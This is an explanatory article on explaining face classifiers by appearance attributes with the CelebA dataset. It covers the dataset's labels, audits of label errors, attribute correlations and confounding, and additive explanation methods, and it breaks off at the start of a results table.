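# Explaining face classifiers by appearance attributes with the CelebA dataset

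## Face classifiers, the CelebA dataset and explanation by attribute

A face classifier is a program that assigns a photograph of a face to a category such as "young", "smiling" or "attractive". Nearly all of those in use are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. Explaining such a classifier means stating what in the photograph led to its answer. One way to do this is to measure how much other visible traits, such as grey hair, a beard or lipstick, changed the prediction. This requires a large collection of faces labelled with such traits. The usual one is CelebA (short for CelebFaces Attributes), which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with forty yes/no labels each. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015) released it with their paper *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*.

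### From pixels to a prediction

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In the copy of CelebA that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, supplies, a picture is 218 pixels high and 178 wide, and each pixel has three values between 0 and 255 for its red, green and blue. One face therefore comes to 116,412 numbers. The network puts these through layer after layer of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps, and ends with a single number f(x), where x stands for the picture. That number can take any value, positive or negative. Liu and colleagues turned it into a probability with the logistic function:

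p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

Here y = 1 means that the attribute is present. An f(x) of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an f(x) of 2 gives about 0.88. This probability is the score. The classifier predicts "young" if the score is above a threshold, commonly 0.5, and "not young" if it is below.

A classifier's score can change without changing its prediction. Grey hair might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.60 and leave the prediction the same, or lower it from 0.51 to 0.49 and reverse the prediction. Some explanation methods account for the score and others for the reversal, so the same attribute can seem important under one method and unimportant under another. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also make a classifier look better than it is. *CASL* (2026) reports 99.0 per cent accuracy on baldness for a recent CelebA classifier, yet that classifier finds only 68 per cent of the bald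 faces. The accuracy is high because so few faces in the dataset are bald that "not bald" is nearly always correct.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the rule that turns pixels into a score. It compares the network's score for each labelled photograph with the label and adjusts the weights, the factors in the network's multiplications, to shrink the gap. A finished network has millions of weights, and reading them does not help much, even though anyone with the file can do so. Each weight multiplies the output of earlier weights, so no single weight stands for grey hair, and what a weight contributes varies with the picture. Liu and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in their own network. They ranked the neurons in its top layer (the units whose outputs the weights combine) by how much each helped predict a given attribute. Reaching 90 per cent of the original performance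 took the best tenth of the neurons, and that tenth differed between attributes. Information about a trait is therefore spread across many units that also serve other purposes.

### What CelebA contains

Liu and three colleagues at The Chinese University of Hong Kong built CelebA for predicting attributes from uncontrolled photographs, in which pose and lighting vary and objects cover parts of the face. They were interested in attributes because they help verify whether two pictures show the same person, identify people and search for images; explaining classifiers was not their aim. Training a deep network to predict attributes requires a great many labelled faces, and CelebA was twenty times larger than the largest public dataset of the time.

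CelebA's pictures came from CelebFaces, a collection for face recognition. The version of CelebFaces in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) already had the totals now quoted for CelebA, 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, all from the Internet. Liu and colleagues added the annotation. "A professional labeling company" marked each picture with forty attributes and five key points (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth), which makes about 8.1 million attribute labels. Liu and colleagues did not describe the workers' instructions, and Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that many of the labels are wrong or inconsistent.

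The dataset is divided by person into three parts. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on images of the first eight thousand people, trained a last-stage classifier on the next thousand, and tested on the remaining thousand. Later users call the middle part the validation set and use it to choose their settings. In TensorFlow's copy, the parts hold 162,770, 19,867 and 19,962 images. The division is by person because each celebrity appears about twenty times. If some of those pictures were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could score well on "big nose" by recognising the person and repeating the label.

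By kind, the forty attributes are these:

| Kind | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Accessories | Eyeglasses, Wearing Earrings, Wearing Hat, Wearing Necklace, Wearing Necktie |
| Hair on the head | Bald, Bangs, Black Hair, Blond Hair, Brown Hair, Gray Hair, Receding Hairline, Straight Hair, Wavy Hair |
| Facial hair | 5 o'Clock Shadow, Goatee, Mustache, No Beard, Sideburns |
| Facial features and skin | Arched Eyebrows, Bags Under Eyes, Big Lips, Big Nose, Bushy Eyebrows, Chubby, Double Chin, High Cheekbones, Narrow Eyes, Oval Face, Pale Skin, Pointy Nose, Rosy Cheeks |
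| Expression | Mouth Slightly Open, Smiling |
| Makeup | Heavy Makeup, Wearing Lipstick |
| Age and sex | Male, Young |
| Overall judgements | Attractive, Blurry |

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), who transferred many of these labels to a larger collection in *MAAD-Face*, group them differently. They put makeup with hats and earrings under accessories, and Attractive in a category of its own called "other".

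The names look alike and record rather different things. Eyeglasses refers to an object that is either on the face or not. Male records how a person looked to an annotator, and Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, accordingly treat it as perceived sex and make no claim about anyone's biology or identity. Attractive is an opinion, and Blurry describes the photograph. No Beard runs backwards, since a "yes" means that something is missing. All forty are yes/no, so that Young cuts the whole of adult life in two at an age that nobody has stated. (The same laboratory later published *CelebA Dialog*, which grades attributes such as Smiling by degree.)

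CelebA also has no labels for wrinkles or ethnicity, so Terhörst and colleagues had to take their race labels from another dataset. An explanation that uses only CelebA's labels cannot include wrinkles, even if a classifier of "young" relies heavily on them.

MMLAB, the multimedia laboratory of The Chinese University of Hong Kong, sets out the terms of use on the dataset's page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. CelebA is available for non-commercial research only, so a firm may not build it into a product, including an explanation tool. Users agree not to sell, trade or reproduce any portion of the images or of data derived from them, and not to pass the dataset on, although an organisation may make copies for internal use at a single site. The laboratory does not own the pictures, disclaims responsibility for their content, and can end anyone's access at any time. It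 releases the identities of the people pictured only on request, for research, but TensorFlow's copy includes an identity number with each picture by default. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) lists CelebA among the face datasets whose makers did not obtain informed consent from the people pictured. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) uses the labels as a benchmark for explanations, but warns that they reflect annotators' judgements and the biases of the dataset, and releases no face-attribute model for deployment.

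### A heat map and an attribute explanation of one classifier

The more familiar way of explaining an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the photograph on which the score most depended. Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing one, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which is the last to retain information about position. In a ResNet, a standard type of image network, that layer divides a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid and has several hundred or more channels, each responding to some pattern. For each channel, Grad-CAM computes how much the score would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly, and averages the results over the grid to get the channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph. Bright patches show where channels that raise the score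 were active.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a 50-layer ResNet that they had trained on CelebA to tell young faces from old. For a man and a woman whom the network classified as young, Grad-CAM highlighted the man's chin, which surprised them, and the area around the woman's eyes. The man's map would look the same whether the network had responded to the absence of a beard, the line of the jaw or the smoothness of the skin. They also generated an older version of another woman's face, which the network still classified as young. The highlighted area moved from her eyes to her forehead and chin, but this did not explain the mistake.

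Bjøru and colleagues then explained the same classifier by attributes. They used an image generator to add glasses to the man and the first woman, and neither prediction changed. When they gave both grey hair, the prediction for the man changed to "old", while the woman's stayed "young". Across the 1,505 test photographs of people without grey hair whom the classifier had called young, they estimated a probability of 0.318 that grey hair alone would reverse the prediction. The corresponding figure for glasses was 0.002. The generated grey hair was of poorer quality than the other edits, and Bjøru and colleagues concede that this may have contributed to the man's result. Still, this explanation is a claim about grey hair that readers can check and dispute, and the heat map provided no such claim.

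The same difficulty arises with other targets. Park and He averaged Grad-CAM maps for a classifier of Attractive over the 64 highest-scoring faces in each of four groups. The bright area lay around the nose and mouth for young women and on the upper forehead for older men. A bright forehead could reflect grey hair, a receding hairline or a hat, and Park and He use the maps only to compare locations. In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (2020), de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues ran several heat-map methods on a single photograph and got visibly different maps of the same prediction. None of the maps could show whether the person's sex or age had affected the prediction, which an auditor would most want to know.

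Unlike attribute explanations, heat maps need no labels, so they can expose a dependence on the background or on anything else that nobody thought to label. They also show location. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes heat maps for showing users where to look without showing why the region is relevant, but it also criticizes explanations in words for having no visible link to the cues in the picture. The choice between the two depends on the question, and a list of regions is of little use for finding out whether age, sex or makeup influenced a judgement about a person.

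### The form of an attribute explanation

To produce an attribute explanation, a researcher picks a target attribute, whose prediction needs explaining, and a set of explanatory attributes. The researcher then states how each explanatory attribute changed the prediction of the target. In the example above, the target is Young, and the explanatory attributes are Eyeglasses and Gray Hair.

The choice of explanatory attributes affects the explanation. Bjøru and colleagues chose the attributes that correlate most strongly with the target. They warn against choosing attributes by what one expects should guide the classifier, because this could leave out the attributes needed to describe unwanted behaviour. The set can also be too broad. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, the target is a combination of eight attributes, including Smiling and Heavy Makeup, and six of the eight are also among the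 38 used to explain it, so the target is partly explained by itself.

For images in CelebA, researchers can take the attribute values used in an explanation from the dataset's labels. For any other photograph, they need an attribute predictor, a separate model that estimates from the image whether each trait is present. Its accuracy varies by attribute. The classifier in *CASL*, for example, is right about Eyeglasses 99.6 per cent of the time and about Big Nose 83.5 per cent of the time.

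A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over many images, either a whole dataset or a subgroup such as women without glasses. An attribute that is important globally may not help explain a particular prediction. De Mijolla and colleagues found that the perceived sex of the person had the largest global influence on their classifier of the Attractive attribute, and that age, eyeglasses and blond hair were also important. When the classifier judged one man not attractive, being male had pushed towards that judgement, but being young had pushed against it.

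Suppose that, according to an explanation, lipstick raised a woman's score for Attractive. The bias may be in the labels, if the annotators favoured lipstick and the classifier learned their preference. It may be in the classifier, if the classifier gives lipstick more weight than the labels warrant because lipstick and the Attractive label were correlated in its training data. Or it may be in the explanation, if lipstick doesn't affect the classifier's score and the explanation method has attributed to lipstick the effect of something that usually accompanies it, such as being a woman. Only in the third case is the explanation unfaithful, that is, wrong about what the classifier responds to, but its wording would be the same in all three.

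Saying that an attribute "moved the prediction" also implies a comparison, and the methods fall into four families according to the comparison they make. The first divides the score among the attributes, as de Mijolla and colleagues do with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The second finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to an attribute and measures whether a step along it raises the score; *E-TCAV* (2026) is a recent example tested on CelebA. The third edits the photograph so that the same face appears with and without the attribute, and runs the classifier on both versions. The fourth estimates causal effects, which requires a model of how the attributes influence one another, so that making a person older in the model also makes grey hair more likely.

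## What CelebA's labels record: errors, disagreement and correlation

Some of the forty labels name objects and others record opinions, so they cannot all be wrong in the same sense. Two people who look for eyeglasses in the same clear photograph should agree, and if they do not, one of them has made a mistake or the photograph is unusual. Two careful annotators can disagree about Big Nose without either being wrong, because nobody has fixed the size at which a nose becomes big. Measurement would not settle a disagreement about Attractive, since two people may respond to the same face differently.

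One can count labeling errors for Eyeglasses, but for Big Nose only after choosing a definition. For Attractive, one can only measure how often people agree. Some attributes fall between these cases. Young depends on a person's age, which is a fact, but CelebA contains no ages to check the label against. Bald seems clear in most cases but is ambiguous for a shaved head.

Nobody outside the project knows which definitions CelebA's annotators used. Liu and colleagues say only that a company did the labelling and, in a footnote, that the labels describe the dominant face in each picture. The footnote calls the labellers "users", which is an odd word for a labelling company. Makers of newer datasets disclose more. For *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a face collection with 42 yes/no labels, 66 paid annotators were trained on a set of guidelines, and a team of five checked random samples of their work.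 Training gives annotators a shared threshold for what counts as a big nose, though it cannot show where the true one lies. Another remedy is to grade attributes instead of labelling them yes or no. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) uses CelebA-Dialog's scores from 0 to 5 for Bangs, Smiling, No Beard, Young and Eyeglasses. Grades lose less information than yes/no labels, but somebody still has to decide the boundary between a 2 and a 3.

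### Do two people give the same labels?

Wu and colleagues ran the first systematic study of how consistent and accurate CelebA's labels are. They first measured how often people agree with each other, without using CelebA's own labels. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA pictures, cropped to the face, for all forty attributes. The annotators disagreed on Eyeglasses three times, each time because the glasses were pushed up on the person's head. They disagreed on Attractive 377 times and on High Cheekbones 512 times, the latter about as often as if both had guessed at random. Only twelve attributes reached 95 per cent agreement. Twenty had 85 per cent or less, including Young, Heavy Makeup, Black Hair and Brown Hair.

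These counts make rare attributes look more consistently labelled than they are, because two annotators who answered "no" to every picture would agree perfectly. The annotators disagreed on Bald only 18 times, which puts it among the twelve consistent attributes. But in a sample of duplicates that Wu and colleagues drew later, CelebA's labels make only about 3 per cent of faces bald, or some 30 in 1,000, and 18 disagreements is a lot for so few bald faces.

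Wu and colleagues' second test checked the labels in CelebA itself. The dataset contains some photographs more than once, because the same picture of a celebrity often appears on several websites with different brightness or cropping. Wu and colleagues used face-recognition software to find very similar pictures of the same person, then checked them by eye and kept 5,068 pairs showing an identical face. With consistent labelling, both pictures in a pair would have the same forty labels. Every attribute was labelled differently within some pairs, from 10 pairs for Eyeglasses to 860 for Pointy Nose.

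To compare rare and common attributes, they divided the number of contradictory pairs by the number that random labelling would produce. If a share p of the faces carries a "yes", the calculation comes to:

inconsistency = contradictory pairs / (5,068 × 2p(1 − p))

The result is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for labels assigned at random. For Attractive, p is 0.557, so random labels would produce about 2,500 contradictions. The actual number was 482, which gives an inconsistency of 0.19.

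| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators (of 1,000) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Big Nose | 286 | 343 | 0.157 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |

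In the last row, two annotators could not agree on high cheekbones at all, yet the company's labels differ on only 7 per cent of the duplicates. One worker may have labelled both copies, which would make the labelling look more reliable than it was. Or the company's workers may have been consistently marking something other than high cheekbones. Park and He found a correlation of 0.683 between High Cheekbones and Smiling in CelebA, and a smile lifts the cheeks. If the workers relied on smiles, an explanation that attributes a higher score to high cheekbones is largely about smiling.

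Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, had earlier used a looser test that compared all the photographs of one person. Their measure is 0 when every picture has the same label and 100 when the pictures split evenly. They also found CelebA's labels inconsistent, but this is weaker evidence than the duplicates because a celebrity's hair and weight change over the years, so only part of the variation can be error.

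### How often the labels are wrong

Measuring an error rate requires correct answers, so Wu and colleagues limited their third test to the twelve attributes on which their annotators had largely agreed. For each attribute, they took at least 500 pictures labelled "yes" in CelebA and at least 500 labelled "no". Two people relabelled the pictures and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a single answer for each.

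Terhörst and colleagues had also audited CelebA's labels while building MAAD-Face. Three evaluators judged 50 randomly chosen "yes" pictures and 50 "no" pictures for each of the forty attributes. Their answers matched CelebA's labels 85 per cent of the time. The team reported accuracy and precision (the share of "yes" labels that the evaluators upheld), which together give the error rates for "yes" and "no" labels. The table compares these rates with those from the other audit.

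| Attribute | Wu and colleagues: wrong among "yes" | Wu and colleagues: wrong among "no" | Terhörst and colleagues: wrong among "yes" | Terhörst and colleagues: wrong among "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8% | 0% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 12% | 8% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% | 28% | 2% |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 0% | 18% |
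| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 32% | 0% |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 20% | 8% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 6% | 8% |

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues swap the two error rates for Mouth Slightly Open, assigning the 20 per cent rate to the "yes" labels. Their table must be correct, because when they later corrected this attribute throughout the dataset, the share of "yes" labels rose from 48.3 to 63.4 per cent. That could only happen if most of the errors were among the "no" labels. The abstract also puts the highest error rates at 40 per cent, although Bald, Wearing Necklace and Goatee all have higher rates.

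Most of the large errors fall on the rarer value, including for No Beard, where the rarer value is "no". This happens even when annotators are careful. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 people are bald, and that annotators label all of them correctly but also label 1.5 per cent of the other 98,000 as bald. There would then be 2,000 correct "bald" labels and 1,470 wrong ones, so 42 per cent of the faces labelled bald would have hair.

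Wu and colleagues suggest three causes but say they are guessing. Short stubble makes it unclear whether there is a beard or a goatee. Bald, Gray Hair and Mouth Slightly Open have vague definitions. The company's workers may also have seen the full photograph, where a necklace or tie is visible, while the new annotators saw only the cropped face. If so, many of the necklace "errors" are correct labels for the full photograph, and whether they matter depends on how tightly a classifier's input is cropped.

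Small samples can explain some of the differences between the two audits. With only 50 pictures on each side, a true error rate of 40 per cent can easily be measured as anything from 26 to 54 per cent, which is enough to explain the gap for Bald. The gap for Goatee is too large for this explanation, since one team rejected 57 per cent of the "yes" labels and the other 6 per cent. The two teams evidently had different ideas of what a goatee is. Terhörst and colleagues caution that their figures reflect the subjective opinion of three people and should serve only as indicators. They report a little over 16,000 judgements across three datasets, which works out at one per picture and attribute, so there was no second opinion on doubtful cases.

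Their 85 per cent gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" labels, however rare one of them is, so it isn't the share of CelebA's labels that are right. For Bald, their accuracy is 84 per cent, the average of 68 per cent for "yes" and 100 per cent for "no". But if only 3 per cent of faces are labelled bald, about 99 per cent of the Bald labels in the dataset are correct. The overall figure also includes attributes that the other audit left out because no answer could count as right. The evaluators agreed with CelebA on 81 per cent of the Attractive labels and 62 per cent of the Oval Face labels. They accepted only 26 of the 50 faces labelled "young" as young, which matters because researchers so often set out to explain Young.

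*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more incorrect labels. Each image has forty labels, so if just 1 per cent of all labels were wrong, scattered at random, about a third of the images would have at least one error. Someone using a particular attribute in an explanation needs the error rate for that attribute, and specifically for the label (present or absent) that the explanation relies on. Neither the one-third estimate nor the 85 per cent figure is much help with that.

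### Errors with a pattern

A network cannot learn random labelling errors, because nothing in the picture predicts them. Wu and colleagues corrected Mouth Slightly Open for the whole dataset, which makes it possible to show that the errors in this attribute are not random. They first labelled the test set by hand, then trained several classifiers on random parts of the corrected labels and had them vote on the remaining pictures. They accepted the vote where the classifiers agreed and a hand check found few errors, and sent the rest to annotators or to another round. In all, they labelled 60,858 pictures by hand. They dropped 166 pictures as unusable and gave the new value "information not visible" to another 797 in which something hid the mouth.

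They then trained four kinds of network on the old labels and on the new. The networks were about 94 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the old labels, and a little over 95 per cent accurate when trained and tested on the new ones. Networks trained on the old labels but tested on the new ones were only 85 to 86 per cent accurate.

The correction had changed at least 30,000 labels, or about 15 per cent of the dataset, from "no" to "yes". A classifier that judged every mouth correctly would agree with the old labels only about 85 per cent of the time, and networks trained on the new labels agreed with the old test labels at roughly that rate. Networks trained on the old labels reached 94 per cent agreement. To do so, they had to reproduce many of the errors, which was possible only if the errors were associated with something visible in the pictures. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports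 that the errors correlate with the labels Smiling, Blurry and High Cheekbones, which describe some of these visible features.

Heat maps averaged over the test set are consistent with this. For one of the four networks, training on the corrected labels produced a map centred on the mouth, while training on the original labels produced one with no discernible focus there. If an explanation of the network trained on the original labels shows that smiling raises its score for an open mouth, that explanation may well be faithful to the classifier, even though the classifier learned this behaviour from mistaken labels.

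Since then, researchers have looked for ways to train despite such errors as well as to correct them. *ProbLog4Fairness* assumes during training that the errors depend on attributes such as Smiling, and so recovers part of the benefit of corrected labels. Training on the corrected labels improved the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, by 10.18 per cent. *DiffInf* (2026) looks for individual pictures that contradict their labels, which keep affecting the network's weights even late in training. It repairs these examples, whereas earlier approaches would drop them or reduce their influence. These methods help most for attributes with a right answer, such as whether a mouth is open. Whether a face is attractive has no right answer, so the Attractive label can't be corrected in this way.

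### What label errors do to an explanation

Label errors also affect explanations directly, whenever a researcher compares pictures that have an attribute with pictures that lack it and goes by the labels. Take a classifier of Young that never saw the Bald labels, and suppose that baldness truly lowers its score by 0.50, from an average of 0.90 to an average of 0.40. Of the pictures labelled bald, only 56.6 per cent show a bald person. Their average score is 0.566 × 0.40 + 0.434 × 0.90, or about 0.62. Of the pictures labelled not bald, 0.4 per cent show a bald person, and the average is very nearly 0.90. The comparison therefore gives

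0.50 × (0.566 − 0.004) = 0.28

and nearly half of the effect has disappeared, although the classifier has not changed. In general, if e₁ is the share of wrong labels among the "yes" pictures and e₀ the share among the "no" pictures, what remains is

measured difference = true difference × (1 − e₁ − e₀)

With the error rates that Wu and colleagues found, the factor is 0.97 for Eyeglasses, 0.56 for Bald, 0.42 for Goatee and 0.39 for Wearing Necklace. The errors therefore also distort rankings of attributes. If glasses and a goatee had the same effect on a classifier, comparing them by their labels would make glasses look more than twice as important.

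The formula assumes that a mislabelled face scores like other faces with the same true attribute value. This is doubtful for Bald, because people wrongly labelled bald probably have thin or very short hair, and the classifier may respond to that too. The assumption clearly fails for Mouth Slightly Open, where the "yes" pictures contain too many smiles and the "no" pictures too few, or the reverse, so the comparison includes the effect of smiling. Such errors can enlarge an effect, create one or reverse its sign, and no single factor corrects for them.

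### Which attributes go together

Even perfect labels would leave a problem, because the traits themselves tend to occur together. Park and He computed the correlations among 39 of the attributes over all 202,599 pictures. A correlation of 1 means that every picture has both attributes or neither, −1 means that every picture has exactly one of the two, and 0 means that neither attribute helps to predict the other.

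| Pair of attributes | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup | 0.802 |
| Wearing Lipstick and Male | −0.789 |
| High Cheekbones and Smiling | 0.683 |
| Heavy Makeup and Male | −0.667 |
| Double Chin and Chubby | 0.534 |
| Wearing Necktie and Male | 0.330 |
| Wearing Lipstick and Young | 0.252 |

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured a similar correlation between lipstick and Male in the training images (0.80, ignoring the sign) in *MANCE*, a study of how to remove one attribute from a network's internal representation without damaging others. After lipstick, the attributes most strongly correlated with Male were Heavy Makeup, No Beard, Attractive and 5 o'Clock Shadow.

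Park and He grouped the attributes by correlation and found two large groups. The first has sixteen attributes, including Young, Smiling, No Beard, lipstick, makeup and jewellery. The second has fourteen, including Male, Gray Hair, Bald, Eyeglasses, Wearing Necktie, Chubby and the kinds of facial hair. They then assigned each picture to the group for which it showed the largest proportion of attributes. Among pictures in the first group, the estimated probability of the label Attractive was 0.747 for women and 0.284 for men. Among pictures in the second, it was 0.059 for women and 0.099 for men. An explanation of Attractive must therefore account for the label's correlation with sex, and for the explanatory attributes' correlations with sex and with each other. Liu and colleagues had seen some sign of these correlations in 2015, when they grouped the weights of their own network and found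 Attractive in the same group as Heavy Makeup.

Two attributes can be only moderately correlated and still leave almost no examples of one combination. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that 99.96 per cent of the 6,642 training faces labelled Mustache are also labelled Male, but the correlation is moderate because most men have no mustache. That leaves about three pictures for studying how a mustache affects a classifier's judgement of women. Those three may be labelling mistakes, since Wu and colleagues found that nearly 10 per cent of the "yes" labels for Mustache were wrong. Similarly, 99.91 per cent of the faces labelled 5 o'Clock Shadow are labelled Male. A larger sample of celebrities would not help much, because few female celebrities have a mustache or stubble.

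### A thousand invented faces

An invented example shows how such correlations mislead. In a group of 500 women and 500 men, 400 of the women and 10 of the men wear lipstick. The correlation between wearing lipstick and being male is therefore −0.79, the same as in CelebA. A classifier that uses only lipstick answers "attractive" when it detects lipstick and "not attractive" otherwise.

The classifier calls 80 per cent of the women attractive and 2 per cent of the men, a difference of 0.78. With lipstick held fixed, however, sex has zero effect on the classifier's answer. Changing the face of a woman who wears lipstick to a man's, with the lipstick left in place, does not change the answer, and the same holds for every face in the set. The difference therefore does not show that being a woman in itself raises the score by 0.78.

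Both numbers are correct, and they answer different questions. The 0.78 describes whom the classifier favours, which would matter a great deal to the men. The zero describes what the classifier responds to, and that is what an explanation of the classifier is supposed to state. (One might object that a person who had been a man would probably not have worn lipstick, so that the lipstick ought to change along with the sex. That is a reasonable question too, but answering it requires a model of how the attributes influence one another.)

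A second classifier ignores lipstick and labels every woman "attractive" and no man. It labels 400 of the 410 people with lipstick attractive, or 98 per cent, and 100 of the 590 without, or 17 per cent. Lipstick therefore seems to have an effect of 0.81, although adding or removing it would not change any prediction. This is **confounding**, in which a third factor, here sex, influences both the attribute and the prediction, and so produces a difference in predictions that the attribute did not cause.

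The two classifiers work in entirely different ways but give the same answer for 890 of the 1,000 faces. Only the 100 women without lipstick and the 10 men with it can distinguish them. If those 110 faces are missing from the data or mislabelled, comparing pictures cannot show which classifier one has.

When the odd cases are present and both lipstick and sex are labelled, one can compare women and men who have the same lipstick label. The first classifier treats them identically, whether or not they wear lipstick. This comparison works only for labelled confounders. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suspect that an unlabelled feature links blond hair to sex in CelebA's pictures. They measured how far a classifier's heat map for a hair attribute overlapped with its heat map for Male, then retrained on selections of pictures in which the two labels were less correlated.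 The overlap shrank with the correlation for Wavy Hair but stayed the same for Blond Hair. Their inference about blond hair is tentative because a heat map shows only location. They also found a high overlap for Eyeglasses, which they traced to different features in the same part of the face.

The link between lipstick and sex is a **spurious correlation**, used here to mean an association that reflects how the data came about and need not hold elsewhere. The link is real in CelebA, but the dataset consists of celebrities, mostly photographed by professionals, and the figure would probably be much lower in a set of passport photographs or photographs of children. Serianni and colleagues use the term a little differently, for cases in which a model relies on something that is associated with the target but has no causal connection to it. Keeping the two meanings separate is clearer, because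 the data can contain a correlation that a classifier never uses.

When a classifier does use a correlated feature, that feature is a **shortcut**. If the first classifier had been trained to recognise women, lipstick would have been a good shortcut. It gives the right answer for 890 of 1,000 faces, but fails for every woman without lipstick and every man with it. Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Those trained by Serianni and colleagues used much the same regions of the face to detect lipstick as to detect Male. When the target is Attractive, though, it is hard to say whether lipstick is a shortcut, because we would need to know what the target means apart from the labels. If the annotators found lipstick attractive, then lipstick is part of what this label records.

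### Where the bias sits

The labels, the classifier and the explanation can all be biased at once, and in the lipstick example each bias can be measured. Suppose that annotators called 70 per cent of the faces with lipstick attractive, and 40 per cent of otherwise similar faces without it. The *labels* then contain a preference of 0.30 for lipstick. The first classifier, trained on these labels, predicts "attractive" for every face with lipstick and for no others. Its predictions therefore differ by 1 between the two groups, and the extra 0.70 is a bias of the *classifier*. If somebody then compares women with men and reports that sex changed the prediction by 0.78, that is a bias of the *explanation*, because sex had no effect on the prediction.

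Each problem needs a different repair. New labels from other annotators could remove the first. The second remains if the classifier has already learned from the old labels, so it has to be retrained, perhaps on pictures in which lipstick and the label are less closely tied. The third needs a better method of explanation, with no change to the labels or the classifier. Finding out which repair is needed takes three separate measurements: how annotators respond to the same face with and without lipstick, how the classifier responds to the same two pictures, and whether the explanation matches the classifier's response. CelebA's labels alone help only with the first measurement, and they supply only part of it because the faces with lipstick differ from those without in many other ways. Park and He therefore decline to say how much of the link between Attractive and the other attributes comes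 from the choice of pictures, the definitions, the annotators or the model.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which attribute they belong to. A classifier learns from errors in its target attribute, as the networks did with the open mouths, and a faithful explanation will reflect what it learned. The classifier may never have seen the errors in an explanatory attribute, in which case they distort only the explanation. In the example above, the errors in Bald did not affect the Young classifier. Its true dependence on baldness was 0.50 throughout, and even if it were retrained on corrected labels for Young, a comparison using the old Bald labels would still show 0.28.

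## Dividing a prediction score among attributes

An attribute explanation can take the form of a sum. For example, a score of 0.85 for Attractive might be divided into 0.40 that the face would have scored without youth or makeup, 0.20 added by youth and 0.25 added by makeup. One way to get such a sum is to train a second model that imitates the classifier by adding up attribute scores. Another is to remove attributes from the photograph in every combination and average the changes in the score. Both methods require choosing a rule for dividing the credit, and the choice matters most for attributes that go together as closely as lipstick and makeup do in CelebA.

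### An additive imitation of the classifier

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, approximated a classifier's score by a weighted sum:

ŷ ≈ α₁(I)·y₁ + α₂(I)·y₂ + … + αₙ(I)·yₙ + b

Here I is the image and ŷ is the classifier's score for the target attribute, before it is converted into a probability. Each yᵢ is an attribute predictor's score for explanatory attribute i, positive if the attribute seems present and negative if it seems absent. The weight αᵢ(I) depends on the image, and b is a constant. The attribute's contribution is the product αᵢ(I)·yᵢ, so an absent attribute contributes positively when its weight is also negative. For one face, Goatee had a negative score and a negative weight, so it raised the score for Attractive. A reader who sees a long bar marked "goatee" could easily think that having a goatee raised the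 score.

A second network, a 152-layer ResNet that Chen and colleagues call the explainer, sets the weights for each image. Training adjusts the explainer to reduce the squared difference between the sum and the classifier's score. Training doesn't use the correct labels, because the aim is to copy the classifier, including its mistakes.

An explainer trained only in this way tends to rely on a few attributes and neglect the rest, because it can choose different weights for each face. For example, if the classifier's score for a face is 2.0 and the Eyeglasses score is −4.0, a weight of −0.5 on Eyeglasses and zero on everything else gives exactly 2.0. The explainer could match the classifier's score for every face like this without explaining any of the predictions.

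Chen and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the prior loss, for straying from a rough first estimate of the weights. In their CelebA experiment, the classifier and the attribute predictors share most of their layers. To estimate the weight of attribute i, one shifts the shared activations slightly in the direction that raises yᵢ, and divides the resulting change in the target score by the change in yᵢ:

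wᵢ = Δŷ / Δyᵢ

These estimates rest on strong assumptions, so the penalty fades as training goes on. In epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data), the explainer minimises

(ŷ − Σ αᵢ(I)·yᵢ − b)² + (β/√t) · ‖α/‖α‖ − w/‖w‖‖²

The last term scales both sets of weights to the same length, so it compares only their proportions. With β = 0.2, the value for CelebA, the penalty is multiplied by 0.2 in the first epoch and by 0.02 in the hundredth, so by then the explainer is mostly matching scores.

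Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older standard image network, to predict all 40 attributes, then picked one as the target and explained it by the other 39. They used Attractive, Heavy Makeup, Male and Young as targets because they reasoned that local traits can describe a trait of the whole face but not the reverse.

| Target attribute | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of the explainer | Average deviation between their scores |
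|---|---|---|---|
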